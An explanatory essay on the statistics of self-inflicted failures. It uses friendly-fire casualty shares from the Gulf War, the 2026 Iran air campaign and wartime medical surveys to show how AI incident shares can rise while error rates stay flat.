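# Why self-inflicted failures can dominate as external threats shrink in AI deployment

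## What is a self-inflicted failure, and what can an incident statistic measure?

A self-inflicted failure is harm caused by an error of the system, its operator or its defences, and it needs no attacker. Friendly fire, in which soldiers hit their own side, is a military example. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, attributes 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. A share that high could mean that errors were unusually common, or that the enemy did so little damage that ordinary errors accounted for much of the total. Statistics on AI incidents are ambiguous in the same way.

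Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds and account changes. In the first year, attackers trick the agent 60 times into paying out money or handing over an account. The agent, or the staff who set it up, cause another 20 incidents by mistake, such as a refund to the wrong customer. The shop then spends heavily on its defences, and in the second year attackers succeed only 30 times, while mistakes again cause 20 incidents. The annual safety report shows the shop's own errors rising from 25 to 40 per cent of all incidents, and a board member who reads it asks whether the agent has become worse.

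### Count, share, rate and exposure

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (count) | 60 | 30 |
| Own errors (count) | 20 | 20 |
| All incidents (count) | 80 | 50 |
| Own errors as a share of all incidents | 25% | 40% |
| Tasks the agent handled (exposure) | 1 million | 1 million |
| Own errors per million tasks (rate) | 20 | 20 |

A count is the number of incidents, or of harms, in a period. A share is one cause's count divided by the count from all causes. Here, the share is 20 out of 80 in the first year and 20 out of 50 in the second. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred, here the number of tasks the agent handled. A rate is a count divided by exposure.

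On these figures, the agent's error rate did not change and the total number of incidents fell by 30. The board member could not have worked that out from the share. If the agent had handled two million tasks in the second year, its 20 errors would be ten per million, half the old rate. If it had handled half a million, they would be 40 per million, double the old rate. The share would be 40 per cent in both cases, because it does not depend on the number of tasks.

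Epidemiologists have the same problem with causes of death. According to lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh, a rate in epidemiology usually divides one kind of thing by another, such as deaths by the living population. A proportion divides a part by its whole, such as deaths from one cause by deaths from all causes. Counts alone also mislead. The textbook *Gordis Epidemiology* discusses a chart of cancer deaths that has no population figures. If the population grows as fast as the deaths do, the risk of dying from cancer has not changed.

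A share also depends on what else goes into the total. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) list British and American deaths in the warfighting phase of the Iraq war, from 21 March to 30 April 2003. Friendly fire caused 6 of the 33 British deaths (18 per cent) and 19 of the American deaths (14 per cent). Both totals include accidents, which caused 17 of the British deaths. If each death is classified as before but the totals include only enemy action and friendly fire, the British share rises to 43 per cent and the American share to only 17 per cent.

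Exposure takes the most judgement to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity for error. *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts* (Syms, 2008) divided the number of British friendly-fire incidents by unit-days, because a longer operation with more troops gives more opportunity for incidents. A unit-day is one battalion-sized unit in combat for one day. *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, a chapter in a US Army newsletter of April 1992, suggested that the number of engagements might predict the risk best. The two measures can differ because a battalion that fires on ten targets in a day has more chances to pick a wrong one than a battalion that fires on none, but each counts as one unit-day.

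The same choice arises with AI agents. An agent that moves from two-minute tasks to two-hour tasks takes many more steps per task, and it can go wrong at each one. Its errors per task may rise while its errors per hour of work fall, and both measures are valid.

### What counts as friendly fire

For the comparison with AI, friendly fire (or fratricide) means casualties from weapons that one's own side or an ally fired at what they believed was the enemy. The definition includes allies to cover cases like the Gulf War, when missiles from American A-10 aircraft killed nine British soldiers in their armoured carriers.

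The Office of Technology Assessment found no universally accepted definition of friendly fire. Older, broader definitions cover anyone hurt by a weapon from their own side, except the weapon they were using themselves. Under these definitions, a faulty shell that drops short onto friendly troops is friendly fire, but one that bursts in the gun and kills the gunner is an accident. The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command defines the term narrowly, as deliberately firing on your own side while "believing that you are engaging the enemy". The Office of Technology Assessment chose a definition between the two, which excluded purely mechanical malfunctions but included every other case in which friendly personnel came under fire from weapons that other friendly personnel were operating.

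The Training and Doctrine Command was circulating a second, broader definition of fratricide at about the same time. Under the version in *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, soldiers commit fratricide if they use their weapons intending to kill the enemy or destroy his equipment, and unintentionally hurt friends. This includes a soldier who shoots at a real enemy and hits a comrade behind a thin wall, whom the narrow definition excludes. Most of the incidents that units reported from the American invasion of Panama involved ricochet, blast and penetration in towns and other close terrain, where soldiers did not know how far the effects of their weapons would carry.

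Robert Stevenson, in *Not-So Friendly Fire* (2006), drew on the Australian Army's war in Vietnam to argue that armies had hidden the problem of friendly fire, partly by defining it too narrowly. His own classification includes cases in which friendly personnel kill or injure other friendly personnel with no enemy involved. It also includes attacks on the enemy that knowingly endanger friendly troops.

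The Office of Technology Assessment thought the choice of definition made little material difference, because few incidents result from equipment failure alone. The choice makes more difference for AI, where failures that don't involve mistaking someone for an enemy, such as a chatbot inventing a legal precedent, are common enough to matter. Self-inflicted failure is therefore a wider category than friendly fire, closer to the old broad definitions than to the Army's narrow one. The close counterpart of friendly fire in an AI system is an error by its defences, as when a fraud filter wrongly flags an honest customer and suspends the account.

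The victims of self-inflicted AI failures also differ from those of friendly fire. Poynter (2014), a journalism institute, advised writers not to use "friendly fire" when a force aiming at an enemy hits civilians, or when someone shoots at his own side on purpose. AI failures of this kind often hurt bystanders, such as a pedestrian in the path of an automated car, so the military idea of an "own side" has no exact equivalent in AI.

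### Attacks, misuse and errors

AI harm can also come from misuse, in which a user turns a properly working system against someone else. This cause has no real place in casualty statistics. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) separates security, misuse and failure, and gives an example of each.

An attack is a deliberate attempt by an outsider to make a deployed system fail or act against its operator or users. In Atherton and McGregor's example, someone manipulates a support chatbot into transferring control of an account. In misuse, a person uses a working AI system to harm someone else. A scammer who clones a voice to trick someone into sending money is misusing a cloning tool that works as designed. Atherton and McGregor's example of a self-inflicted failure is a legal drafting tool that fabricates an authority, which then goes into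 a court filing even though no one intended the error.

A comparison with friendly fire should separate attacks from misuse, although both have a culprit outside the company and could be called "external threats". An enemy in war works against the force that counts the casualties. The person who manipulates the chatbot is an enemy in that sense, because he works against the system and its operator, and better defences can stop him. The voice-cloning scammer instead uses the cloning system as a weapon against someone else. If a thief robbed a shop with a stolen army rifle, the army would not count the shopkeeper as a casualty of enemy fire.

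Suppose the online shop's second-year record had also included 50 cases in which criminals got the agent to write convincing scam letters to strangers. The shop's own errors would then be 20 of 100 incidents. Their share would have fallen from 25 per cent to 20 instead of rising to 40, even though the numbers of errors, attacks and tasks that year would be unchanged.

Attacks and errors are harder to separate, because one event can involve both. Someone attacked the support chatbot, but it could hand over the account only because its designers had let it do so without a further check. Atherton and McGregor's description of a security incident covers this case, since it includes an attacker exploiting a vulnerability or an "unsafe permission structure". They describe their categories as aids to analysis that can overlap. The definition of self-inflicted failure depends on whether the harm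 would have happened without an attacker. Here it would not have, so the event counts as an attack and the design error as a contributing cause. An engineer deciding what to repair may still care more about the design error.

The share of incidents attributed to the shop's own errors depends on how it classifies incidents with two causes. Suppose 10of its 30 second-year attacks succeeded because of a permission mistake. If the shop files these 10 as attacks, its own errors make up 40 per cent of incidents. If it files them as errors, the figure is 60 per cent. If it records both causes, attacks and errors each make up 60 per cent, and the shares add up to 120 per cent.

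Friendly-fire researchers have also struggled to assign each incident a single cause. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a gunner who aims at a friendly target because he is disoriented, but who will not fire unless he also fails to identify it. Either error could be called the cause. Syms found about 1.5 causes per incident in a British catalogue of historical incidents, but thought this was a serious underestimate because researchers who studied single cases in more depth tended to find more. He added that the number depends on whether a study tends to "lump" causes or "split" them.

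### What an AI incident record is

An AI incident record is a database of reported AI harms or near-harms. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US organisation, keeps the AI Incident Database, which follows the example of aviation and road-safety records. Anyone can submit a report. Cases range from an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian to a trading algorithm that set off a sudden market crash. To qualify, an event must involve alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors judge this by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Several news reports about one event count as one incident.

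Atherton and McGregor accept a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. A dangerous robot qualifies if a nearby worker disconnects its power, but usually not if it detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. By the same logic, an attack blocked by a built-in filter would normally not be recorded in the database. A fall in recorded attacks could therefore mean fewer attackers, or the same number of attackers and better filters.

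The database also includes labels from a taxonomy developed for the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. The taxonomy separates attacks on AI systems, malicious use, and system failures, much like the division above, though software assigned the labels. Its intent field is less useful for this division because a hijacked chatbot and a voice-cloning fraud both involve someone acting on purpose.

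Other records define an incident differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles a monitor from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident requires actual harm, so the robot that the worker disconnected would not count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025. Totals from two records can be compared only after checking what each one includes.

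The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) keeps a crash record that does not depend on journalists or volunteers. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may still report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more of them.

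These records mostly lack data on exposure. Air travel has an accepted measure in the passenger mile, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. The database has no such denominator for AI, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting its counts as comparative safety rates without one. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and it cautions that a company with more crashes may have driven many more miles. In a 2026 comment, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked NHTSA to require standardised reporting of miles travelled (IIHS, 2026).

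## How can a share rise when the failures are no more frequent?

Incident records rarely include exposure, so people who use them often rely on shares instead of rates. Anyone can calculate a share from a list of incidents, but it changes whenever the number of incidents from any cause on the list changes.

### The formula

Let S be the number of self-inflicted harms in a period and A the number of harms from attacks. Leaving misuse aside, the self-inflicted share is S/(S + A), which equals 1/(1 + A/S). The share therefore depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. It can be calculated from the odds, S/A, and the odds from it, where the odds are the number of self-inflicted harms for each harm from an attack. A share of 50 per cent means odds of 1, whether the service had 10 harms of each kind or 3,000. The Gulf War's 24 per cent means odds of about 0.32, or roughly one friendly-fire death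 for every three other combat deaths.

The table starts with one year of an imaginary AI service and gives four versions of a later year.

| | Tasks (millions) | Self-inflicted harms (S) | Attack harms (A) | Share, S/(S + A) | Odds, S/A | Self-inflicted harms per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 0.11 | 10 |
| Only attacks fall | 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 1.0 | 10 |
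| Attacks and errors both fall | 1 | 5 | 2 | 71% | 2.5 | 5 |
| Use grows tenfold, attacks stay level | 10 | 50 | 90 | 36% | 0.56 | 5 |
| Use grows tenfold, attacks grow with it | 10 | 50 | 900 | 5% | 0.06 | 5 |

If the service makes half as many errors and attackers almost never succeed, total harm drops from 100 to 7. The self-inflicted share still rises from 10 to 71 per cent, because successful attacks fall much further than errors do.

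When use grows tenfold and the error rate halves, each task is safer, but the number of self-inflicted harms rises fivefold, from 10 to 50. Readers can't infer either change from the self-inflicted share of all harms. That share rises to 36 per cent if the number of successful attacks stays the same and drops to 5 per cent if that number grows in line with use, even though the service's own errors are the same in both cases.

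The share rises whenever S/A rises. That happens if errors increase while attacks hold steady or fall, if errors hold steady while attacks fall, if both fall but attacks fall by a larger factor, or if both increase but errors increase by a larger factor. A rising share therefore shows only that errors increased, attacks fell, or both.

A reader who also has the total can work out the counts, since S is the share multiplied by the total. In the online shop's report, the share of errors rose by a factor of 1.6 and the total fell by the same factor, so the number of errors did not change. Self-inflicted harms have increased only if the share rose by a larger factor than the total fell.

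The self-inflicted share also rises unevenly as attacks fall. With 10 errors a year, cutting attacks from 90 to 80 raises the share by about one percentage point, from 10 to 11 per cent. Cutting them from 20 to 10 raises it by 17 points, and cutting them from 10 to none raises it by 50. If a security team prevented ten more attacks every year, the share would rise slowly for several years and then quickly, with no change in the number of errors. Once no attacks succeed, the share is 100 per cent, even for a service with only one error a year.

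### Proportionate mortality

Epidemiologists call a cause's share of all deaths its proportionate mortality. It can differ widely between two places that have the same death rate from that cause. Suppose two towns each have 100,000 inhabitants, and 150 people in each die of heart disease in a year. If 1,500 people die of all causes in the first town and 600 in the second, heart disease accounts for 10 per cent of deaths in the first and 25 per cent in the second. The risk of dying from it is 1.5 per 1,000 in both towns, and the percentage is higher in the second only because fewer people there die of other causes.

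Proportionate mortality equals the death rate from one cause divided by the death rate from all causes, because the population cancels out. Comparing two groups' shares therefore compares their risks only if both groups have the same death rate from all causes. Otherwise, the shares show how deaths divide among causes in each group, which is useful for deciding what to investigate, but not which group is in more danger from any one cause.

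Researchers sometimes have to work with shares anyway. A trade union may have death certificates for its former members but no record of how many members were alive each year. Epidemiologists can then calculate a proportionate mortality ratio, which divides a cause's share of deaths among the workers by its share in the general population. This ratio is biased upwards because people in work tend to be healthier than the general population. If workers die of lung cancer at the general rate but of all causes at only 80 per cent of the general rate, the ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25, which wrongly suggests a 25 per cent excess of lung cancer deaths.

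An AI incident record with no exposure data has much the same limitation as the union's file of death certificates. Two companies' self-inflicted shares fairly compare their error rates only if both companies have the same total number of incidents per task. A company with unusually good security has fewer incidents per task, just as the healthy workforce had fewer deaths per worker, so its errors make up a larger share and look more frequent than they are.

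### American aircraft in the 2026 Iran campaign

The losses of American aircraft in the war with Iran show the same arithmetic in reverse, with a share that fell because the enemy became more successful. The United States and Israel began the campaign, which the American military named Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. On the night of 1–2 March, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. (CENTCOM, or US Central Command, runs American operations in the Middle East.)

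Iran shot down its first crewed American aircraft, an F-15E and an A-10 attack aircraft, on 3 April. *At least one crew member still missing* (Mednick, Toropin and Kim, 2026) described this as "the first time U.S. aircraft have been downed in the conflict", which is true only if the three jets shot down in Kuwait are excluded. For a month, friendly fire had accounted for all three crewed aircraft shot down. On 3 April its share dropped to three of five, or 60 per cent. The number of friendly-fire losses was still three, so the drop was not due to better identification of friendly aircraft.

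Even the figure of five was uncertain that day. An American official told Mednick and colleagues that it was unclear whether the A-10 had crashed or been shot down. If it had crashed by accident, the share would have been three of four. Three days later, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that enemy fire had hit the A-10.

The share was 100 per cent on both 2 March and 1 April, but the rate of friendly-fire losses per flight must have fallen between those dates. All three losses had occurred by 2 March, after only a few days of flying. Airforce Technology (2026), citing CENTCOM, reports more than 12,000 combat flights by 1 April, so friendly fire had by then brought down at most one aircraft per 4,000 flights. Flights are only a rough measure of exposure, because a flight that never comes within range of Kuwaiti weapons adds to the total without adding any chance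 of that error.

In June the army lost an AH-64 Apache helicopter in the Strait of Hormuz. *Iranian Drone Took Out U.S. Apache Downed in the Strait of Hormuz* (Greet, 2026) reported that officials believed an Iranian Shahed drone was responsible. *Axios* (2026) reported the next day that the United States had not determined whether Iran had done it intentionally, and Iran's deputy foreign minister denied responsibility. The Pentagon's inspector general later listed the helicopter as shot down. If Iran's weapons brought it down, the friendly-fire share becomes three of six. Whether it was a deliberate attack is a separate question, and the answer may never be public.

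These figures cover only crewed aircraft that were shot down. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists all the aircraft that news reports and official statements describe as lost or damaged. According to Army Times, the version of 13 May had 42 entries, so friendly fire accounts for 7 per cent of the list.

| What goes into the total | Date | Friendly fire | Total | Share |
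|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft shot down | 2 March | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Crewed aircraft shot down | 3 April | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Crewed aircraft shot down, with the Apache | June | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| All aircraft lost or damaged | 13 May list | 3 | 42 | 7% |
| Crewed aircraft lost or damaged | 13 May list | 3 | 17 | 18% |
| All aircraft lost or damaged | 5 October list | 3 | 81 | 4% |

Of the 42 entries, 25 are drones, and leaving them out raises the share to 18 per cent. Five are refuelling tankers that Iranian missiles and drones damaged on the ground in Saudi Arabia, and one is an F-35 fighter that took ground fire and flew back to base. Two are transport aircraft that American forces blew up themselves because they could not fly them out of Iran after a rescue mission. Those two are not friendly fire, since nobody mistook them for the enemy, and it would be odd to call them errors. The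 mission happened only because Iran had shot down the F-15E.

The 5 October version lists 81 aircraft, and the friendly-fire share falls to 4 per cent. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* that the additions include jets damaged in a September strike on a base in Jordan and helicopter losses from the inspector general's report. More than half of the 39 extra entries are MQ-9 Reaper drones, whose total rose from 24 to 45. Another eight are F-15s that were lightly damaged and have returned to service, and each counts the same in the total as a jet destroyed over Kuwait.

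The revision reflects partly later fighting and partly late reporting. American forces blew up four small AH-6 helicopters during the April rescue, but the May list left them out, as Army Times pointed out at the time. Adding them to the October list lowered the friendly-fire share by a fraction of a percentage point. The Congressional Research Service warns that its number may change again because of classification, continuing combat and attribution problems.

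### The disputed tanker crash

Friendly fire is only one kind of self-inflicted failure, and the share of all such failures in the list depends heavily on one event. On 12 March two KC-135 refuelling tankers collided over western Iraq. One crashed, killing all six people on board, and the other landed with a badly damaged tail. CENTCOM's *Six Confirmed Deceased in Loss of U.S. KC-135 Over Iraq* (2026) ruled out both hostile and friendly fire. Long War Journal's *Iran-backed Iraqi militias claim downing of US aircraft* (2026) reported that Iraqi militias allied with Iran said they had shot the tanker down.

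In May, *What the Pentagon Didn't Say About a Deadly Crash*, by Ryan, Youssef and Harris, reported a third possibility. Initial intelligence indicated that militias had fired anti-aircraft weapons in the area at about the time of the collision, and that the pilots may have taken evasive action. CENTCOM's leaders, relying on more highly classified information, thought those reports were mistaken and might have reflected missiles aimed at ground targets. Military officials told the reporters they expected the Air Force-led investigation to find an "avoidable mishap" by pilots in congested airspace. The October list still gives no cause.

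The self-inflicted losses include the three F-15Es and an MQ-4C surveillance drone, whose loss the May list attributes to a mishap. That makes 4 of 42, or 10 per cent. If the two tankers collided because of a pilot error, they count too, and the share rises to 6 of 42, or 14 per cent. If the pilots were dodging militia fire, the collision would not have happened without an attacker, and the share stays at 10 per cent.

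The difference is far larger for deaths. According to Army Times, the six people on the tanker were the only fatalities in the May list. Friendly fire caused none of these deaths. Self-inflicted failures caused either all six or none, depending on what the investigators conclude about a single collision. Counting aircraft and counting deaths are both reasonable ways to measure harm, but they give very different results for this campaign.

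### Small numbers

Three of five is an exact description of what happened up to 3 April, but it is uncertain as an estimate of an underlying tendency, such as the share of friendly fire to expect in a similar campaign. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in at least 95 per cent of repeated trials.

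The simplest method treats each loss as independent, with the same fixed probability of being friendly fire. With three of five losses, the standard exact calculation gives an interval for that probability of 15 to 95 per cent. With three of three, the interval is 29 to 100 per cent. The two overlap so much that the apparent drop on 3 April is no evidence that the underlying probability changed. Three of 42 gives a narrower interval, 1.5 to 19 per cent, but it measures a different share, because the 42 include drones and damaged aircraft.

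Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the three F-15Es were not independent losses. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired all three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. If so, the pilot made one mistaken identification and acted on it three times. The share on 3 April would have been one loss in three if he had stopped after the first missile, and zero if he had recognised the aircraft.

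A more cautious calculation counts incidents instead of aircraft. One of the three incidents was friendly fire and two were Iranian shoot-downs, which leaves the friendly-fire share almost unknown, with an interval from 1 to 91 per cent. The rate is also very uncertain, because one incident in 12,000 flights is compatible with an underlying frequency anywhere from about one in 2,200 flights to one in 470,000.

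If every incident causes m casualties, clustering makes the variance of the share 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the simple method gives. Here ρ (rho) measures how similar in cause casualties from the same incident are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than casualties from different incidents, and 1 if they always have the same cause. A friendly-fire incident normally produces only friendly-fire casualties, so ρ is close to 1 and the factor is close to m.

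Suppose a force suffers 60 casualties in 20 incidents of three casualties each, and friendly fire causes 15 of them. The share is 25 per cent. If the 60 casualties were independent, an approximate interval would run from 14 to 36 per cent. Since there were only 20 separate events, the variance is three times as large, and the interval runs from 6 to 44 per cent. Real incidents vary in size, which usually makes the estimate even less certain, because one very large incident can determine the result.

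Losses to enemy action also come in clusters. The strike in Jordan put the eight F-15s and an A-10 on the October list at once. An analyst with a full list of incidents can allow for this by drawing whole incidents from it at random, with repeats allowed, recalculating the share, and doing this thousands of times to see how much the share varies. This method, called resampling, needs a reasonable number of incidents of each kind. With only one friendly-fire incident, the analyst can't estimate how much such incidents differ in size.

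The online shop's board could make the same mistake with its 20 errors. If the errors were independent, the shop's 40 per cent share would have an interval of about 26 to 55 per cent. But if one faulty software update caused 15 of them in one afternoon, the shop had only six separate failures that year. The 40 per cent would then depend mostly on how long it took someone to notice the fault.

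## Why did friendly fire cause 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the Gulf War?

In August 1991, six months after the Gulf War, the Pentagon announced that American weapons had killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. They had also injured 72 of the 467 wounded, or 15 per cent. In total, they caused 107 of the 615 casualties, or 17 per cent. Within days, the Los Angeles Times editorial *The Particular Pain of 'Friendly Fire'* (1991) asked why the "rate" of these casualties had soared, although the Pentagon had published only their share of all casualties.

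A few incidents account for much of the 24 per cent. The Pentagon identified 28 friendly fire incidents, and the list that the Office of Technology Assessment reprints shows deaths in only 15 of them. Three incidents caused 17 of the 35 deaths. A Maverick missile from an A-10 aircraft killed seven Marines in one vehicle, American tanks killed six soldiers in a night battle, and an anti-tank missile from one Marine vehicle killed four Marines in another. Without those three, friendly fire would have caused 18 of 131 combat deaths, or 14 per cent.

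The Maverick had malfunctioned in flight, and another soldier died when an artillery shell burst too early. Classing these malfunctions as accidents would reduce the number of friendly-fire deaths from 35 to 27, or 18 per cent of the total.

The Office of Technology Assessment set out four explanations for the high share:

- Total American losses were very low.
- The war was too short for troops to gain experience and make fewer such errors.
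- American forces dominated the battlefield so completely that anything that hit an American soldier was probably American.
- Some American weapons left traces that made friendly fire undeniable.

Of these explanations, only the shortness of the war clearly implies that troops made more errors than usual. Low losses can raise friendly fire's share of deaths even if the number of errors stays the same, and traces affect only how many errors investigators find. American dominance reduced the harm from Iraqi fire, which would raise the share without more errors, but it may also have given American gunners more chances to hit their own side.

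### Few deaths from enemy fire

Low total losses alone don't raise friendly fire's share of deaths. Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* reports that friendly fire caused 3 of the 23 American deaths in action, or 13 per cent, in the invasion of Panama in December 1989. Both the total number of deaths and friendly fire's share were lower than in the Gulf, although three deaths are too few to show much about the underlying tendency. The share depends on the ratio of enemy-fire deaths to friendly-fire deaths, which was only about three to one in the Gulf.

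How much the enemy's weakness explains the high share of deaths from friendly fire depends on what share is normal. Military writers often put it at 2 per cent. For the 35 friendly fire deaths to make up 2 per cent of American combat deaths, the total would have to be 1,750, and the Iraqis would have had to kill 15 times as many Americans as they did. If the normal share is 14 per cent, the total would have to be only 250, and the Iraqis would have had to kill about twice as many.

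Both calculations assume that Americans would have made the same number of errors against a stronger enemy. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, had predicted a ground war of two to three weeks with several thousand casualties. Some analysts cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991) blamed friendly fire on the intensity of modern manoeuvre warfare, so they thought it might still have caused a large share of those casualties. A longer war would have allowed more time for American mistakes as well as Iraqi attacks.

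### Little time to learn

The Defense Department's final report to Congress on the war attributed some incidents to inexperience and predicted that they would "decrease markedly as experience grew". Charles Hawkins, a military analyst who had commanded a rifle company, similarly told Air & Space Forces Magazine that soldiers develop "little tricks of identification" once they have been in combat.

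Hawkins's own figures give the inexperience theory little support. He reviewed four months of casualty reports from one American battalion in Vietnam in 1970, several years into the ground war, and attributed more than 13 per cent of its battlefield losses to friendly fire. In *Friendly Fire*, the Army doctor Sa'adah (1992) looked at casualty surveys from earlier wars and found some incidents that fit the theory. On one battalion's first night of fighting on New Georgia, a Pacific island, friendly fire caused both of its casualties, one killed and one wounded. But he found no evidence that friendly-fire casualties fell overall as troops gained experience.

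These figures can't rule out learning. If troops get better with experience at avoiding both enemy and friendly fire, friendly fire's share of casualties may stay the same even as both kinds become rarer. The Gulf War was too short to provide a test. Thirteen of the 16 incidents between ground forces happened on 26 and 27 February, during a ground offensive that lasted about 100 hours.

### A battlefield where nearly all the fire was American

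The idea that American soldiers faced almost nothing but American fire explains the losses of armoured vehicles much better than it explains deaths. If it were true of casualties as a whole, friendly fire would have caused most American combat deaths rather than about a quarter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American ground units destroyed 27 of their own side's tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, which was 77 per cent of the Army's equipment losses.

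GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the Defense Department's account of friendly fire involving depleted-uranium ammunition, helps to explain the difference. Iraq lost more than 4,000 armoured vehicles to American fire, while Iraqi fire destroyed or disabled fewer than ten American combat vehicles. No Iraqi weapon penetrated the special armour of the 594 most heavily protected American tanks, even with a direct hit. American tank guns could destroy Iraqi tanks from twice the effective range of the best Iraqi tank gun, and they were just as dangerous to an American crew that another crew mistook for Iraqis.

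Weak Iraqi weapons would have raised the friendly-fire share of vehicle losses even if American gunners had made no more mistakes than usual. The amount of American fire and the range of the guns may also have increased the number of mistakes. Loss figures alone can't show how much each effect contributed.

### Weapons that left traces

The Pentagon at first attributed 11 deaths and 15 injuries to friendly fire in six incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*. That would be 7 per cent of the same 148 deaths. The share more than tripled because investigators learned more about events that had already happened.

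Much of the new evidence came from depleted uranium, a very dense and slightly radioactive metal that American tanks fired in armour-piercing rounds. Iraqi tanks had no such rounds. A depleted uranium round that passed through a vehicle left a radioactive trace around the entry and exit holes. Damage-assessment teams reached destroyed vehicles within days and tested for this trace. GulfLINK reports that in most of these incidents, the crews had at first believed that Iraqis had hit them.

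It was easy to mistake friendly fire for Iraqi fire. In a night battle on 27 February, an Iraqi rocket-propelled grenade hit an American tank. One or more American tanks then fired on it and on four others that rushed to help. American tank rounds struck nine of the ten American vehicles damaged or destroyed in the battle, but Iraqi fire hit several of them too. Without the uranium left by American rounds, an investigator who found grenade damage on a burnt-out tank would have had good reason to blame the Iraqis.

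Similar evidence had exposed friendly fire before. American warships in the Second World War carried shells with coloured dye so that each crew could identify its own splashes. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, after a night battle off Guadalcanal the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits from shells with green dye, the colour used by another American cruiser, the *San Francisco*.

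Uranium could reveal only some of the errors, because it could not show who had fired a rifle bullet that killed a soldier. Sa'adah treats the Gulf figures as minimums because investigators did not examine every casualty with the same care. Commanders, who were the main source of reports, also had a reason to under-report because they could be punished for what they disclosed.

### The 2 per cent rule

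The share looked so high in 1991 partly because many people compared it with 2 per cent. Sa'adah traced that figure to Alexandre Percin, a French general who wrote about French losses in the First World War. A 1915 survey of hospitals behind the lines had found that French guns caused 2.2 per cent of the artillery wounds. Percin applied this rate to all 3.3 million French artillery casualties of the war and estimated that French guns had caused about 75,000 of them.

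Percin thought the percentage was "certainly far below reality", but used it because all sides in the French argument would accept it. It came from hospital patients, so it left out men who died before they reached a hospital. It also covered only artillery, not rifles, machine guns or grenades. 75,000 is 1.5 per cent of all 4.9 million French casualties, which is a minimum for artillery alone.

The US Army's Infantry School repeated the figure of 75,000 in a widely used training book but left out Percin's warning. In 1982 Charles Shrader, an Army historian, reviewed 269 incidents and concluded that friendly fire caused "something less than 2 percent" of battle casualties. Incident reports can't support such a percentage, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. Shrader later told a journalist that he had not derived the figure scientifically.

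Nobody could correct the figure from official casualty records, because they seldom identified whose weapon had caused a wound. According to Steinweg, the Army recorded its Korean War casualties on 119,000 punched cards, which had codes for small arms and fragments but not for who had fired. In Vietnam, the Army's rules led staff to record soldiers killed by friendly fire as killed in action or as victims of hostile fire.

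### What the casualty surveys found

In a few campaigns, medical teams tried to establish the cause of every casualty in a unit or battle. Sa'adah recalculated their results using the Army's post-Gulf War definition of friendly fire, which excludes accidents such as a rifle firing during cleaning.

| Survey | Casualties examined | Friendly fire as a share of deaths | Friendly fire as a share of all casualties |
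|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 15% | 12% |
| Bougainville autopsies | 91 (all deaths) | 24% | – |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | – | 11% |
| Vietnam autopsies | 500 (all deaths) | 10% | – |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 24% | 17% |

(The Gulf total is two lower than the Pentagon's first figure because the Defense Department later revised the number of deaths from 148 to 146.)

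James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon, carried out the New Georgia and Burma survey on his own initiative because he was interested in body armour. Every casualty in his units passed through his aid station. He recorded how each man was hurt, then interviewed survivors in the rest camps after the fighting. Under his broader definition, which included weapons accidents, friendly fire caused 18 per cent of casualties.

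On Bougainville, another Pacific island, the Army sent a team of surgeons, technicians and a pathologist to study two divisions for 66 days. They used interviews and X-rays, and weapons specialists examined the metal surgeons removed. The team also autopsied about a quarter of the dead and found a much higher share of friendly fire among them than in the full survey. Closer examination may have revealed cases the team would otherwise have missed. But the team chose bodies according to its workload and their condition, so this group may not have been typical.

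The Vietnam figures are less direct. The Army's survey teams studied wounds and weapons but published no separate total for friendly fire. Sa'adah therefore counted casualties from four weapons that the enemy was very unlikely to have: the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, artillery and the Claymore mine. Steinweg points out that the Viet Cong captured and used some M16s. In a separate study of 56 deaths from bullets, M16 rounds had caused 11. The records attributed four of those to friendly fire and one to an enemy sniper, and left six unresolved. Sa'adah's method could also miss cases, because it excluded all 1,406 casualties from hand grenades and mortars. The published data did not show which side had used those weapons.

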